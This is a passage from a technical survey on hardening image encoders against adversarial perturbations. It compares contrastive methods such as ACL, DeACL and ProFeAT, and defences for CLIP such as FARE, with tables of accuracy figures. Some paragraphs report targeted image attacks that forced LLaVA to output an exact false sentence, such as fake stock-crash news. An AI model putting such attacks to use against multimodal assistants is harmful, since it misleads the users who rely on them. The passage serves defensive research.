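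### Attacks on embeddings in later studies

Later researchers have mostly kept the label-free attack and measured its effect on a labelled task. For undefended encoders, the results agree well with those of attacks built for the task itself. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) perturbed images to move the embeddings of DINOv2, a large encoder trained without labels, as far as possible from their original direction. Classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1%, compared with 0.0% under an attack built for the classifier. The label-free attack also ruined segmentation (assigning every pixel to an object), whereas an attack built for segmentation left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

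The agreement no longer holds once an encoder has been trained against such attacks. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, without labels and tested it on CIFAR-10. Both attacks used 20 iterations and a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack on the embedding | PGD through the classifier |
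|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| DINO, hardened | 91% | 73% | 2% |

The hardened encoder resists only the kind of attack used in its training. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's breakaway and overlap risks also rely on attacks that measure distance between embeddings, so an encoder could score well on them and still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

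## Mixing clean and perturbed views in contrastive learning

RoCL trains on two clean views and one perturbed view of every image. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared several other mixtures. Its method, Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL), has three variants that differ in how much of the training signal comes from perturbed views.

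### Three ways to pair the views

All three variants build on SimCLR's view-matching task.

- With both views perturbed, PGD changes the two views together to raise the contrastive loss, and the network learns to match the results.
- With one view perturbed, the network matches a perturbed view with a clean one.
- In the dual-stream variant, the network matches two clean views with each other and, separately, the perturbed versions of those views with each other.

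The dual-stream loss gives both streams equal weight:

$$\ell(v,\{v'\})+\ell(v+\delta,\{v'+\delta'\})$$

Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, using five attack iterations. They then added a final layer and trained the whole network adversarially with labels for another 25 epochs. The table gives accuracy in per cent after this fine-tuning, with PGD as the attack.

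| Training before fine-tuning | Perturbed share of views | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.9 | 49.4 |
| SimCLR | none | 81.6 | 50.0 |
| Both views perturbed | all | 78.7 | 50.1 |
| One view perturbed | half | 80.8 | 52.1 |
| Dual stream | half | 82.2 | 52.8 |

The dual stream did best on both measures. Perturbing both views gave lower clean accuracy than skipping this training. Jiang and colleagues think the network learns poor embeddings if it is trained only on the worst case.

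How views are paired seems to matter less than what fraction of them is perturbed. The two variants that perturb half of their views differ by only 0.7 points in robust accuracy, even though one of them, the dual stream, never matches a clean view with a perturbed one. The dual stream is slightly ahead, but this may be partly because it processes four views of each image per step instead of two.

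Fine-tuning with labels probably hides much of the difference between the variants. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) found that fine-tuning greatly improved encoders trained without labels but hardly changed those trained with labels. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) tested five label-free methods on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 26% to 46% with frozen encoders, but only from 45% to 51% after full adversarial fine-tuning. The three ACL variants might therefore differ much more with frozen encoders, but Jiang and colleagues report frozen results only for the dual stream.

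### Separate normalisation statistics

Xie and Yuille had already found that supervised adversarial training works less well when clean and perturbed images share batch-normalisation statistics. ACL uses separate normalisation statistics and parameters for clean and perturbed views, which share all other weights. The table shows clean and robust accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Variant | One shared set | Separate sets, clean one used | Separate sets, perturbed one used |
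|---|---|---|---|
| One view perturbed | 75.2 / 35.6 | 81.5 / 51.6 | 80.8 / 52.1 |
| Dual stream | 73.2 / 40.1 | 82.5 / 52.4 | 82.2 / 52.8 |

Sharing one set lowers robust accuracy by 13 to 17 points, far more than the choice between these variants changes it. The result is even worse than fine-tuning from random initial weights.

When the encoder is frozen, the same weights perform very differently with the two sets. With the clean set, a linear layer reached 91.0% clean accuracy and 0.2% robust accuracy, about the same as for SimCLR. With the perturbed set, it reached 79.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% robust accuracy. Training the layer on attacked images raised robust accuracy to 44.2% with the perturbed set, but only to 0.3% with the clean one. Sharing weights with the perturbed stream therefore gave the clean stream almost no robustness. Getting robust embeddings for clustering would require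 using the perturbed set for every image and accepting the lower clean accuracy.

### Reducing the influence of perturbed views

A successful attack moves the embedding of a perturbed view close to that of a different image. The contrastive loss then pulls the clean view towards the perturbed one, and so towards the wrong image, while also pushing it away from that image. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, call this identity confusion. (InfoNCE is another name for the contrastive loss.)

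Their main remedy is to make the pull between the two embeddings unequal. A weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the clean embedding moves towards the perturbed one, and $1-\alpha$ controls the movement in the other direction. The two pulls are equal at $\alpha=0.5$, while at $\alpha=0.2$ the pull on the perturbed embedding is four times as strong as the pull on the clean one. The weighting changes only the gradients that the two embeddings receive, not their similarity.

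They also treat perturbed views as hard negatives for other images. The closer a perturbed view is to another image, the more strongly the loss pushes the two apart.

Yu and colleagues added the two changes to RoCL and to AdvCL, a method from Fan and colleagues. AdvCL adds a view that keeps only an image's fine detail and uses cluster labels derived from an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. The results below are for frozen encoders on CIFAR-10.

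| Method | Clean, original | Clean, changed | Robust, original | Robust, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 83.8 | 85.7 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| AdvCL | 81.4 | 83.2 | 51.0 | 52.7 |

These robust accuracies were measured against PGD with 20 iterations. RoCL's accuracy was much lower under AutoAttack, so the gains might also shrink under a stronger attack.

In a simpler model with two clean views and one perturbed view, a fixed $\alpha$ below 0.5 raised clean accuracy from 78.9% to 81.3% but left robust accuracy at about 50.2%. Increasing $\alpha$ towards 0.5 as the clean and perturbed embeddings came closer gave 51.4% robust accuracy but only 79.5% clean accuracy. Performance began to drop when $\alpha$ was below 0.2. At $\alpha=1$, where only the clean embeddings move, all images collapsed to one point. Yu and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that perturbed views drag clean ones towards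 other images.

### Weaker augmentation as training continues

The strong cropping and recolouring that contrastive learning needs also harm adversarial training, as Luo and colleagues found. They suggest two reasons.

Heavily altered training images look different from the test images. By one measure, the gap was six times as large as with the mild augmentation used in supervised adversarial training. Robustness around the training images may therefore not carry over to the test images.

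The other reason is that strong cropping can make images of different classes almost identical, for example when both crops are plain black. If two images differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ in every pixel, an attacker can turn both into the same image, and no classifier can label both correctly. But Luo and colleagues measured the smallest distance between classes, which a single pair of blank crops can reduce to zero. This measurement doesn't show how often crops from different classes are that close, so the gap between training and test images seems the better-supported reason.

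No fixed strength of augmentation solved the problem. With a frozen encoder, ACL had an accuracy of 37.6% under AutoAttack at full strength and 41.8% at half strength. Luo and colleagues' method, DynACL, starts at full strength and weakens the augmentation every 50 epochs. It also shifts weight from the clean loss to the perturbed loss:

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1+w)\,L_{\text{perturbed}}$$

Here $w$ starts at 0 and grows as the augmentation weakens, up to a limit set by $\lambda$. Over 1,000 epochs, the schedule gives the final weights below.

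| λ | Weight on the perturbed loss at the end | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 77.8 | 44.8 |
| 1/3 | about 66% | 79.6 | 45.6 |
| 1/2 | about 74% | 79.9 | 46.2 |
| 2/3 | about 82% | 79.8 | 46.5 |
| 1 | about 98% | 80.5 | 46.0 |

Clean accuracy is highest when the clean loss has almost disappeared by the end of training. In ACL, using only perturbed views from the start gave the lowest clean accuracy. These results suggest that a network needs clean views mostly early in training, when it learns what distinguishes images. But the differences between the non-zero values of λ are under a point, and all five models also had an extra training stage.

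DynACL++ adds a stage to DynACL that runs k-means on the clean stream's embeddings and uses the cluster assignments as labels for a short round of adversarial training with TRADES. Omari and colleagues had proposed this use of the cluster index in place of the true label $y$ for k-means but had not tested it.

The extra stage alone raised ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.6% to 43.2%, and the schedules alone raised it to 45.0%. With both, accuracy reached 46.5%, compared with 46.2% for ordinary supervised adversarial training. Clean accuracy was still 4.5 points below the supervised network's. On CIFAR-100, the supervised network was still more accurate under AutoAttack, at 23.3% compared with 20.1%.

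### Learning first and hardening afterwards

Instead of looking for the best mixture, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, split the training into two stages. Their method, DeACL, first trains an encoder $h$ with SimCLR on clean images only. It then freezes $h$ as a teacher and trains a second encoder, the student $s$, to minimise

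$$-\cos\big(s(x),h(x)\big)-\lambda\cos\big(s(x'),s(x)\big)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, $\lambda=2$ and $x'$ is the perturbed image. The attack looks for the $x'$ whose student embedding is least similar to $h(x)$. The loss has the same structure as TRADES, with the teacher's embedding in place of the label. The frozen teacher already guards against collapse, and adding a contrastive loss to this stage lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.3% to 34.2%.

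Splitting the training also lets each stage use its own settings. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 6.9% with strong augmentation in the second stage, and to 34.8% when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was lowered from $5\times10^{-4}$ to ACL's $10^{-6}$. Part of DeACL's advantage over ACL may therefore come from better settings rather than from the separation itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that similar tuning might improve the older methods, though the best settings for learning and hardening conflict.

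Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024), in *ProFeAT*, found that DeACL still trailed supervised training in larger networks. They argue that the student copies its teacher too closely, since SimCLR trains the teacher to tell apart individual images rather than classes. The ProFeAT method also compares the two encoders after SimCLR's projection head, which leaves the student's embeddings freer to differ from the teacher's. In a large network on CIFAR-100, removing the head lowered clean accuracy from 61.1% to 55.4%.

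ProFeAT also gives the student strongly altered images and the teacher mildly altered ones. It uses AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image changes, while DeACL's failed test used SimCLR-style cropping and recolouring, so the two results may not contradict each other.

The table compares frozen encoders on CIFAR-10, each with a linear layer trained on clean images. The perturbation budget is 8/255. WideResNet-34-10 has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-18. The DeACL rows use Addepalli and colleagues' teacher, which gave better results under AutoAttack than the original teacher.

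| Network | Method | Clean | PGD, 20 iterations | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ACL | 77.9 | 42.9 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-18 | AdvCL | 80.9 | 50.5 | 42.6 |
| ResNet-18 | DynACL++ | 79.8 | 49.2 | 46.5 |
| ResNet-18 | DeACL | 80.1 | 53.0 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-18 | ProFeAT | 81.7 | 49.6 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES, with labels | 83.7 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | DynACL++ | 81.0 | 48.3 | 45.5 |
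| WideResNet-34-10 | DeACL | 83.8 | 57.1 | 48.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ProFeAT | 87.6 | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES, with labels | 85.5 | 54.3 | 51.6 |

In the larger network, ProFeAT has the highest accuracy of these methods under AutoAttack, at 52.0%, slightly above TRADES. DeACL does best in the smaller network. Under PGD, DeACL ranks first in both. AdvCL depends heavily on its outside encoder. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.6% to 37.5%.

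None of these figures measures clustering. In the closest test, Addepalli and colleagues classified each image by its ten nearest neighbours, and ProFeAT's accuracy was 87.4% on clean images and 55.8% on attacked ones. However, they designed the attack against a linear classifier, and they note that an attack on the nearest-neighbour method itself would lower accuracy further.

### The cost of attack iterations

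Each attack iteration requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Training on an image with $n$ iterations therefore takes about $n+1$ forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. ACL, DynACL, DeACL and ProFeAT all use five iterations.

An extra iteration adds far more computation in some methods than in others. ACL perturbs two views of every image for 1,000 epochs, so another iteration would add 2,000 passes per image, compared with 100 for DeACL, which perturbs one view for 100 epochs.

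Zhang and colleagues roughly estimate how much time is saved by learning without labels first and adding adversarial training afterwards. If learning without labels takes ten times as long as supervised training and an attack makes each step seven times slower, doing both together takes 70 times as long as supervised training, while doing them one after the other takes about 17 times as long. DeACL, which does them in sequence, took 0.45 days on one graphics card, compared with 2.65 days for ACL, which combines them.

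Addepalli and colleagues tested two and five training iterations on CIFAR-100 with the larger network.

| Method | Clean, 2 iterations | Clean, 5 iterations | AutoAttack, 2 iterations | AutoAttack, 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL | 51.0 | 52.9 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| ProFeAT | 60.4 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 26.9 |
| TRADES, with labels | 60.8 | 61.1 | 24.0 | 25.8 |

Without labels, the three additional iterations add at most 0.7 points of robust accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues count about 1,800 passes per image for ProFeAT, including 1,000 to train the teacher. Using two iterations would save about 300 passes, or a sixth of the total.

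*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ghofrani and Jamshidi, 2025) reduces computation with "free" adversarial training. The method repeats each batch $m$ times, and each backward pass provides gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so the perturbation and the network update together. The paper's version, CF-AMC-SSL, takes 16 crops of every image and pulls their embeddings towards a common average, while a second loss term prevents collapse.

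Training on CIFAR-10 took 97 minutes with either $m=3$ for ten epochs or $m=5$ for six, because both amount to 30 passes over the data. Increasing $m$ from 3 to 5 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.7% to 30.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.8% to 71.9%. The ordinary version, with five attack iterations and 30 epochs, took 530 minutes.

CF-AMC-SSL is fast, but its robust accuracy is well below DeACL's, even though its linear layer was trained on attacked images. Its AutoAttack results also call for caution, because Ghofrani and Jamshidi report higher accuracy for the ordinary version at a budget of 8/255 (26.6%) than at 4/255 (23.9%). A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy under a reliable attack shouldn't rise.

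### Training with a single attack step

Training with FGSM needs only one attack step, but it can fail suddenly. The network becomes very accurate on FGSM examples while its accuracy under PGD drops to zero. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure "catastrophic overfitting". In one experiment from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it happened around epoch 13 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), it happened at epoch 23 with the same budget and at epoch 10 with 16/255.

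FGSM works only if the loss keeps rising in roughly a straight line as the perturbation grows. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes how the loss suddenly becomes strongly curved when training fails. Suppose the loss is 1 for a clean image, rises to 5 at a perturbation of 4/255 and falls back to 1 at 8/255. FGSM jumps straight to 8/255, where the loss is back to 1, so training on FGSM examples doesn't penalise the peak. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak.

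A simple safeguard is to measure PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop when it drops. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, cites a 2025 remedy that works by eliminating label information.

It isn't clear whether the same failure occurs without labels. A contrastive loss could become curved in the same way. But if label information in the perturbations contributes to the failure, training without labels may be less prone to it.

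The free training by Ghofrani and Jamshidi comes closest to testing whether single-step training makes these networks collapse. It takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ before each weight update, but adds it to the perturbation left over from the previous update. Accuracy under PGD with 20 iterations was 33% for CF-AMC-SSL with $m=3$ and 25% for a SimCLR version trained for 167 epochs, so neither network had collapsed. These results don't show whether ordinary FGSM training, which starts with a new perturbation for each batch, also avoids collapse.

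Training DeACL's second stage with one attack step and measuring accuracy under PGD after every epoch would directly test whether the collapse occurs. This would take little compute, since the stage lasts only 100 epochs.

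## Hardening pre-trained image encoders without labels

Many systems now share a few large pre-trained encoders instead of training their own. One of the most common is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and gives an image and its description similar embeddings. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the most similar. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it works for any class with a name, without further training. Clustering methods and chatbots that accept pictures also use CLIP's image embeddings, usually with the encoder frozen.

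An attack on a shared encoder can affect every system built on it. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) perturbed photographs to spoil the captions from OpenFlamingo, which combines CLIP with a language model. They gave the same perturbed photographs to LLaVA, which combines CLIP with a different language model. LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Hardening the encoder could likewise protect all these systems without retraining them.

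### How FARE trains the encoder

The method that Schlarmann and colleagues proposed, FARE, starts from the original encoder and keeps a frozen copy of it, $h_0$. It then trains the encoder $h$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|h(x+\delta)-h_0(x)\|^2$$

For each image, FARE uses ten iterations of PGD to search for the perturbation that moves the embedding from the encoder being trained farthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. A training step then reduces that distance. Because the original embedding is fixed, FARE avoids the moving targets that Ke worried about, and an encoder that shrank all its embeddings to one point would have a high loss.

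DeACL had also trained against a frozen encoder, but its cosine loss preserves only the direction of an embedding. FARE preserves the length as well, which matters because LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the embeddings at their original length.

Training took two epochs on ImageNet, without its labels, and about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP itself.

FARE trains only on perturbed images, so its adversarial proportion η is 1. K-means lost most of its clean accuracy at that setting, but FARE's loss also covers the clean image, because $\delta=0$ lies within the budget. The clean embedding therefore can't have moved farther than the largest distance within the budget, which training reduces. In practice, PGD only approximates this maximum, and the loss sets no separate limit on how far clean embeddings may drift. A later method, LORE, adds one.

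### What a small drift means for texts and clusters

Schlarmann and colleagues proved that small drifts also preserve zero-shot classification. When an image's embedding moves, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most twice the distance moved, divided by the length of the original or the moved embedding, whichever is longer. For example, if the longer embedding has length 20 and the distance is 2, the similarity changes by at most 0.2. They state the bound for clean images, but the proof works for any two embeddings, so the bound also covers the move from a clean image to an attacked one.

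A change of 0.2 would still be large for CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports an average similarity of only 0.285 between an ImageNet photograph and the name of its own class. The theorem therefore guarantees an unchanged classification only when the drift is very small.

In k-means, a point is guaranteed to stay in its cluster if the attack can't move its embedding as far as the nearest cluster boundary. In the earlier example with centroids at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, the point at $(1.5,0)$ is 0.5 from the boundary. If FARE keeps all perturbed embeddings within 0.4 of the original, the point stays in its cluster, even if the centroids come from the old encoder.

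The table shows how far embeddings moved from their original positions on 500 ImageNet images, measured as the square root of the mean squared distance. The attack used 100 iterations and a budget of 4/255. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the label-based alternative to FARE.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 30.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
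| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 17.1 | 18.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 6.9 | 9.0 |

TeCoA moves clean embeddings farther than an attack can move embeddings under FARE. Switching to TeCoA would probably require refitting the clusters, while the old centroids might still be usable with FARE. After refitting, the relevant distance is how far an attack moves an image from its new clean embedding, which these measurements don't show.

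### FARE compared with label-based training

TeCoA applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. PGD perturbs an ImageNet photograph to lower the probability of its true class, and the encoder learns to raise that probability again. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The training uses only the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it can distort the embeddings of anything else. It also uses cosine similarity, which doesn't constrain the length of the embeddings.

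Both methods were trained with the same settings and tested on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. The tests used two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which targeted the classifier using the true labels. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Encoder | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
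| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 80.2 | 37.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 74.2 | 16.6 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 75.2 | 44.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 33.3 |

FARE's clean accuracy on the 13 datasets is 7 points higher than TeCoA's at both training budgets, but its robust accuracy isn't consistently higher. When both train at 2/255, TeCoA is 6.5 points more accurate under the stronger attack. TeCoA also does better throughout on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training.

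FARE compares best with TeCoA when the two have similar clean accuracy. FARE trained at 4/255 and TeCoA trained at 2/255 have nearly the same clean accuracy on the 13 datasets, but FARE is 2.3 points more accurate under the weaker attack and 5.4 points more accurate under the stronger one.

FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255, when both train at that budget, comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. FARE scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% on attacked ones, about chance, while TeCoA falls to 44.0% under attack. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31%.

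With a smaller version of CLIP and a training budget of 1/255, FARE keeps more clean accuracy but loses robustness faster as the attack grows. These results are averages over the same 13 datasets.

| Encoder | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, smaller version | 64.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 1/255 | 53.1 | 38.2 | 26.6 | 9.6 |
| FARE, trained at 1/255 | 60.5 | 38.0 | 20.1 | 2.9 |

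FARE's protection extends beyond the attack used in training. Trained at 4/255, it scores 34.6% on CIFAR-10 under an attack on the classifier. The hardened DINO encoder that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested resisted attacks on its embedding but scored only 2% on the same dataset when PGD targeted the classifier. However, the DINO test used a different budget, allowing changes of 8/255.

On some datasets, accuracy on clean images also falls much more than the average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it falls from 62.6% with the original CLIP to 25.4% with FARE trained at 2/255 and 18.3% at 4/255. FARE's loss preserves embeddings only for its training images, which come from ImageNet and are mostly everyday photographs. Someone who wants to cluster satellite images could add unlabelled ones to FARE's training set, but not to TeCoA's, which needs labels.

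### Replacing the encoder in a finished system

Schlarmann and colleagues also put the hardened encoders into LLaVA, changing nothing else. Without an attack, LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 65.0 with FARE trained at 4/255, and to 55.2 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the original system scored 1.0, compared with 24.0 for TeCoA and 26.3 for FARE, which is less than half of FARE's score without an attack.

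FARE did much better against attacks that try to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as false news of a stock-market crash. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 10,000 iterations, these attacks succeeded in all 150 attempts on the original system and in none with FARE trained at the same budget. With 500 iterations and a budget of 2/255, they succeeded in only 59% of attempts on the original system, so a shorter test would have made it look partly safe.

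### Sim-CLIP and training with captions

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity and compared clean and perturbed embeddings that both come from the encoder being trained. They argue that squared distance works poorly for embeddings with many dimensions, because all points end up about equally far apart. But for embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is exactly 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures differ only in whether they take length into account. Removing FARE's frozen copy of the original encoder is the more important change, because nothing in Sim-CLIP's loss then ties the new embeddings to the original ones, which systems such as LLaVA depend on.

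Without a frozen copy, the encoder could also collapse. Sim-CLIP tries to prevent this with two loss terms. One treats the clean embedding as fixed and moves the perturbed one towards it, and the other does the reverse:

$$-\tfrac12\cos\big(h(x+\delta),\,\mathrm{sg}[h(x)]\big)-\tfrac12\cos\big(h(x),\,\mathrm{sg}[h(x+\delta)]\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) marks the embedding that a term treats as fixed. Each term sends a gradient to one of the two embeddings, and together they give half the gradient of the plain cosine loss. As written, the stop-gradient therefore changes only the size of the training steps and can't prevent collapse. SimSiam, which made the technique popular, also passes one embedding through an extra prediction network, but Sim-CLIP's formula has none. Sim-CLIP may avoid collapse because it starts from a good encoder and trains for only two epochs with a low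 learning rate.

It is also unclear whether Sim-CLIP trains without labels. Hossain and Imteaj say they discarded ImageNet's labels, but their formula for the training attack uses the true label.

The Sim-CLIP paper reports better results than FARE, but it used a weak attack. When LLaVA used a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, its caption score under attack at the same budget was 83.5 in that paper and 40.9 in Schlarmann and colleagues' test. Sim-CLIP scored 90.3 under the weaker attack, which doesn't show how it would do under the stronger one. In zero-shot classification at 4/255, the two methods are nearly equal, averaging 24.4% for Sim-CLIP and 24.0% for FARE over six datasets.

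Waseda and colleagues make a different criticism of FARE. Someone attacking a zero-shot classifier wants to move an image away from a particular text, while FARE's training attack moves it away from its own clean embedding in any direction. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, FARE's attack moved images further from their clean embeddings than TeCoA's attack did (average similarity of 0.27 versus 0.60), but left them closer to their class names (0.17 versus 0.12).

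Their solution adds captions to the attack. Another model writes the captions, so the method needs no human labels. They report that it had the best robust accuracy on 12 of 16 datasets. Its average clean accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues had found the same 7-point gap between FARE and TeCoA. It isn't obvious that the directions described by captions matter more than others for clustering, which has no class names.

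### Image tokenizers

Some newer systems turn an image into a sequence of discrete tokens, much as language models do with text. An encoder produces a series of vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each one with the nearest entry in a fixed list called the codebook. K-means assigns points to centroids by the same rule, so an attack that changes a token moves a vector across a cluster boundary.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues adapted FARE to these encoders in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (February 2026). Token numbers change in jumps and give no useful gradient, so the attack instead moves the vectors that enter the codebook step as far as possible. The defence trains the encoder to minimise the distance between the perturbed vectors and those of the frozen original, summed over all positions. The codebook and everything after it stay unchanged. In principle,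 the vectors don't have to match exactly, because any vector that stays nearest to the same codebook entry gives the same token.

Training ran for one epoch on ImageNet images, with ten attack iterations. The table shows average accuracy for two tokenizers, TiTok on two classification and two retrieval tasks, and UniTok on three classification tasks.

| Training budget | TiTok, clean | TiTok, 2/255 | TiTok, 4/255 | UniTok, clean | UniTok, 2/255 | UniTok, 4/255 |
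|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 74.6 | 52.1 | 27.0 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| 8/255 | 72.2 | 55.2 | 38.3 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 |
| 12/255 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 40.0 | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 |
| 16/255 | 63.5 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 |

Training at 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by less than 3 points. Training at 8/255, twice the strongest test budget, adds 11 to 14 points of accuracy against attacks at 4/255. Larger training budgets add little more, and UniTok does worse on every measure when trained at 16/255 than at 12/255.

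Unlike the training attack, the test attacks targeted the whole system and used the correct answers. They had to estimate gradients through the codebook step by treating it as if it left the vectors unchanged. This worked well enough to defeat the undefended tokenizers, but it might be less reliable against the hardened ones.

The training requires no labels, so it can use any collection of images. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that it takes far less computation than supervised training of the whole system. Robustness learned on ImageNet also carried over to retrieval, a different kind of task.

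### World models

A world model predicts how a robot's surroundings will change after an action, which lets the robot plan by trying out actions in simulation. Many world models have an encoder that turns a camera image into an embedding and a predictor that calculates the next embedding. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks on such models. One perturbs the image until its embedding matches that of another situation, so the robot plans from the wrong starting point. The other leaves the situation recognisable but changes the predicted effect of actions, so the model might predict a move to the right when the robot moves left.

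Training the predictor alone provably can't solve the problem. If an attacker can perturb images of two situations with different outcomes so that both get the same embedding, the predictor must give the same answer for both, which is wrong in at least one case. Likewise, if perturbed images of a cat and a dog have identical embeddings, no clustering algorithm, however robust, can assign them to different clusters.

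Rathbun and colleagues therefore harden the encoder with a version of FARE. They test it on four families of world models (Dino World Model, Le World Model, r2Dreamer and Cosmos 3) and report significant improvements in robustness. The theorem shows only that a robust encoder is necessary, so a predictor or clustering built on one can still be fragile if small differences between embeddings change its output.

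### Clustering with frozen encoders

The VLM4Cluster benchmark by Hu and colleagues used ordinary CLIP embeddings. It used the AnyAttack method with a budget of 8/255, which needs no labels and targets models that combine images and text. The average of 47.3% mentioned earlier came from TEMI, which uses only images and trains a small network to put those with similar embeddings in the same cluster. NTK-SC, which also compares each image with a large collection of nouns, did best overall, at 52.2%.

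Methods that use only images lost 23% to 30% of their clean accuracy, and methods that also use text lost 24% to 28%. If most of the damage happens in the encoder, the two groups should lose similar amounts, as they did here, because all the methods received embeddings of the same perturbed images.

The averages combine very different results. The table gives clustering accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then under attack.

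| Dataset | k-means | TEMI | NTK-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5 / 23.4 | 93.3 / 26.5 | 94.2 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.7 / 13.3 | 66.8 / 10.0 | 68.0 / 16.5 |
| STL-10 | 96.1 / 76.4 | 97.5 / 85.8 | 97.7 / 88.5 |
| ImageNet-10 | 96.0 / 91.8 | 98.8 / 95.2 | 98.8 / 94.4 |
| Food | 57.6 / 57.1 | 75.2 / 67.2 | 69.9 / 61.0 |
| Average of 15 | 58.8 / 44.7 | 64.7 / 47.3 | 68.5 / 52.2 |

Clustering nearly fails on the two CIFAR datasets but is barely affected on ImageNet-10. Image size may explain part of the difference. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels and STL-10 images 96 by 96, and the benchmark enlarges all of them to 224 by 224. Enlarged images have little fine detail, so the perturbation may dominate what the encoder detects at that scale.

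These embeddings may still be vulnerable despite their high scores on ImageNet-10. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, attacks at 2/255 reduced the zero-shot accuracy of undefended CLIP encoders to zero on almost every dataset. The two groups used different versions of CLIP, but an attack with four times that budget should be able to do far more damage than AnyAttack did. An attack computed from the cluster centroids would be a better test.

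It is also unclear what the benchmark measured for k-means and the three other classical methods. Hu and colleagues say they fitted every method to clean training images before the attack, but in their appendix they say they fitted the classical methods to the test images. If those images were already perturbed, the attack could also have moved the centroids, which would make it partly a poisoning attack.

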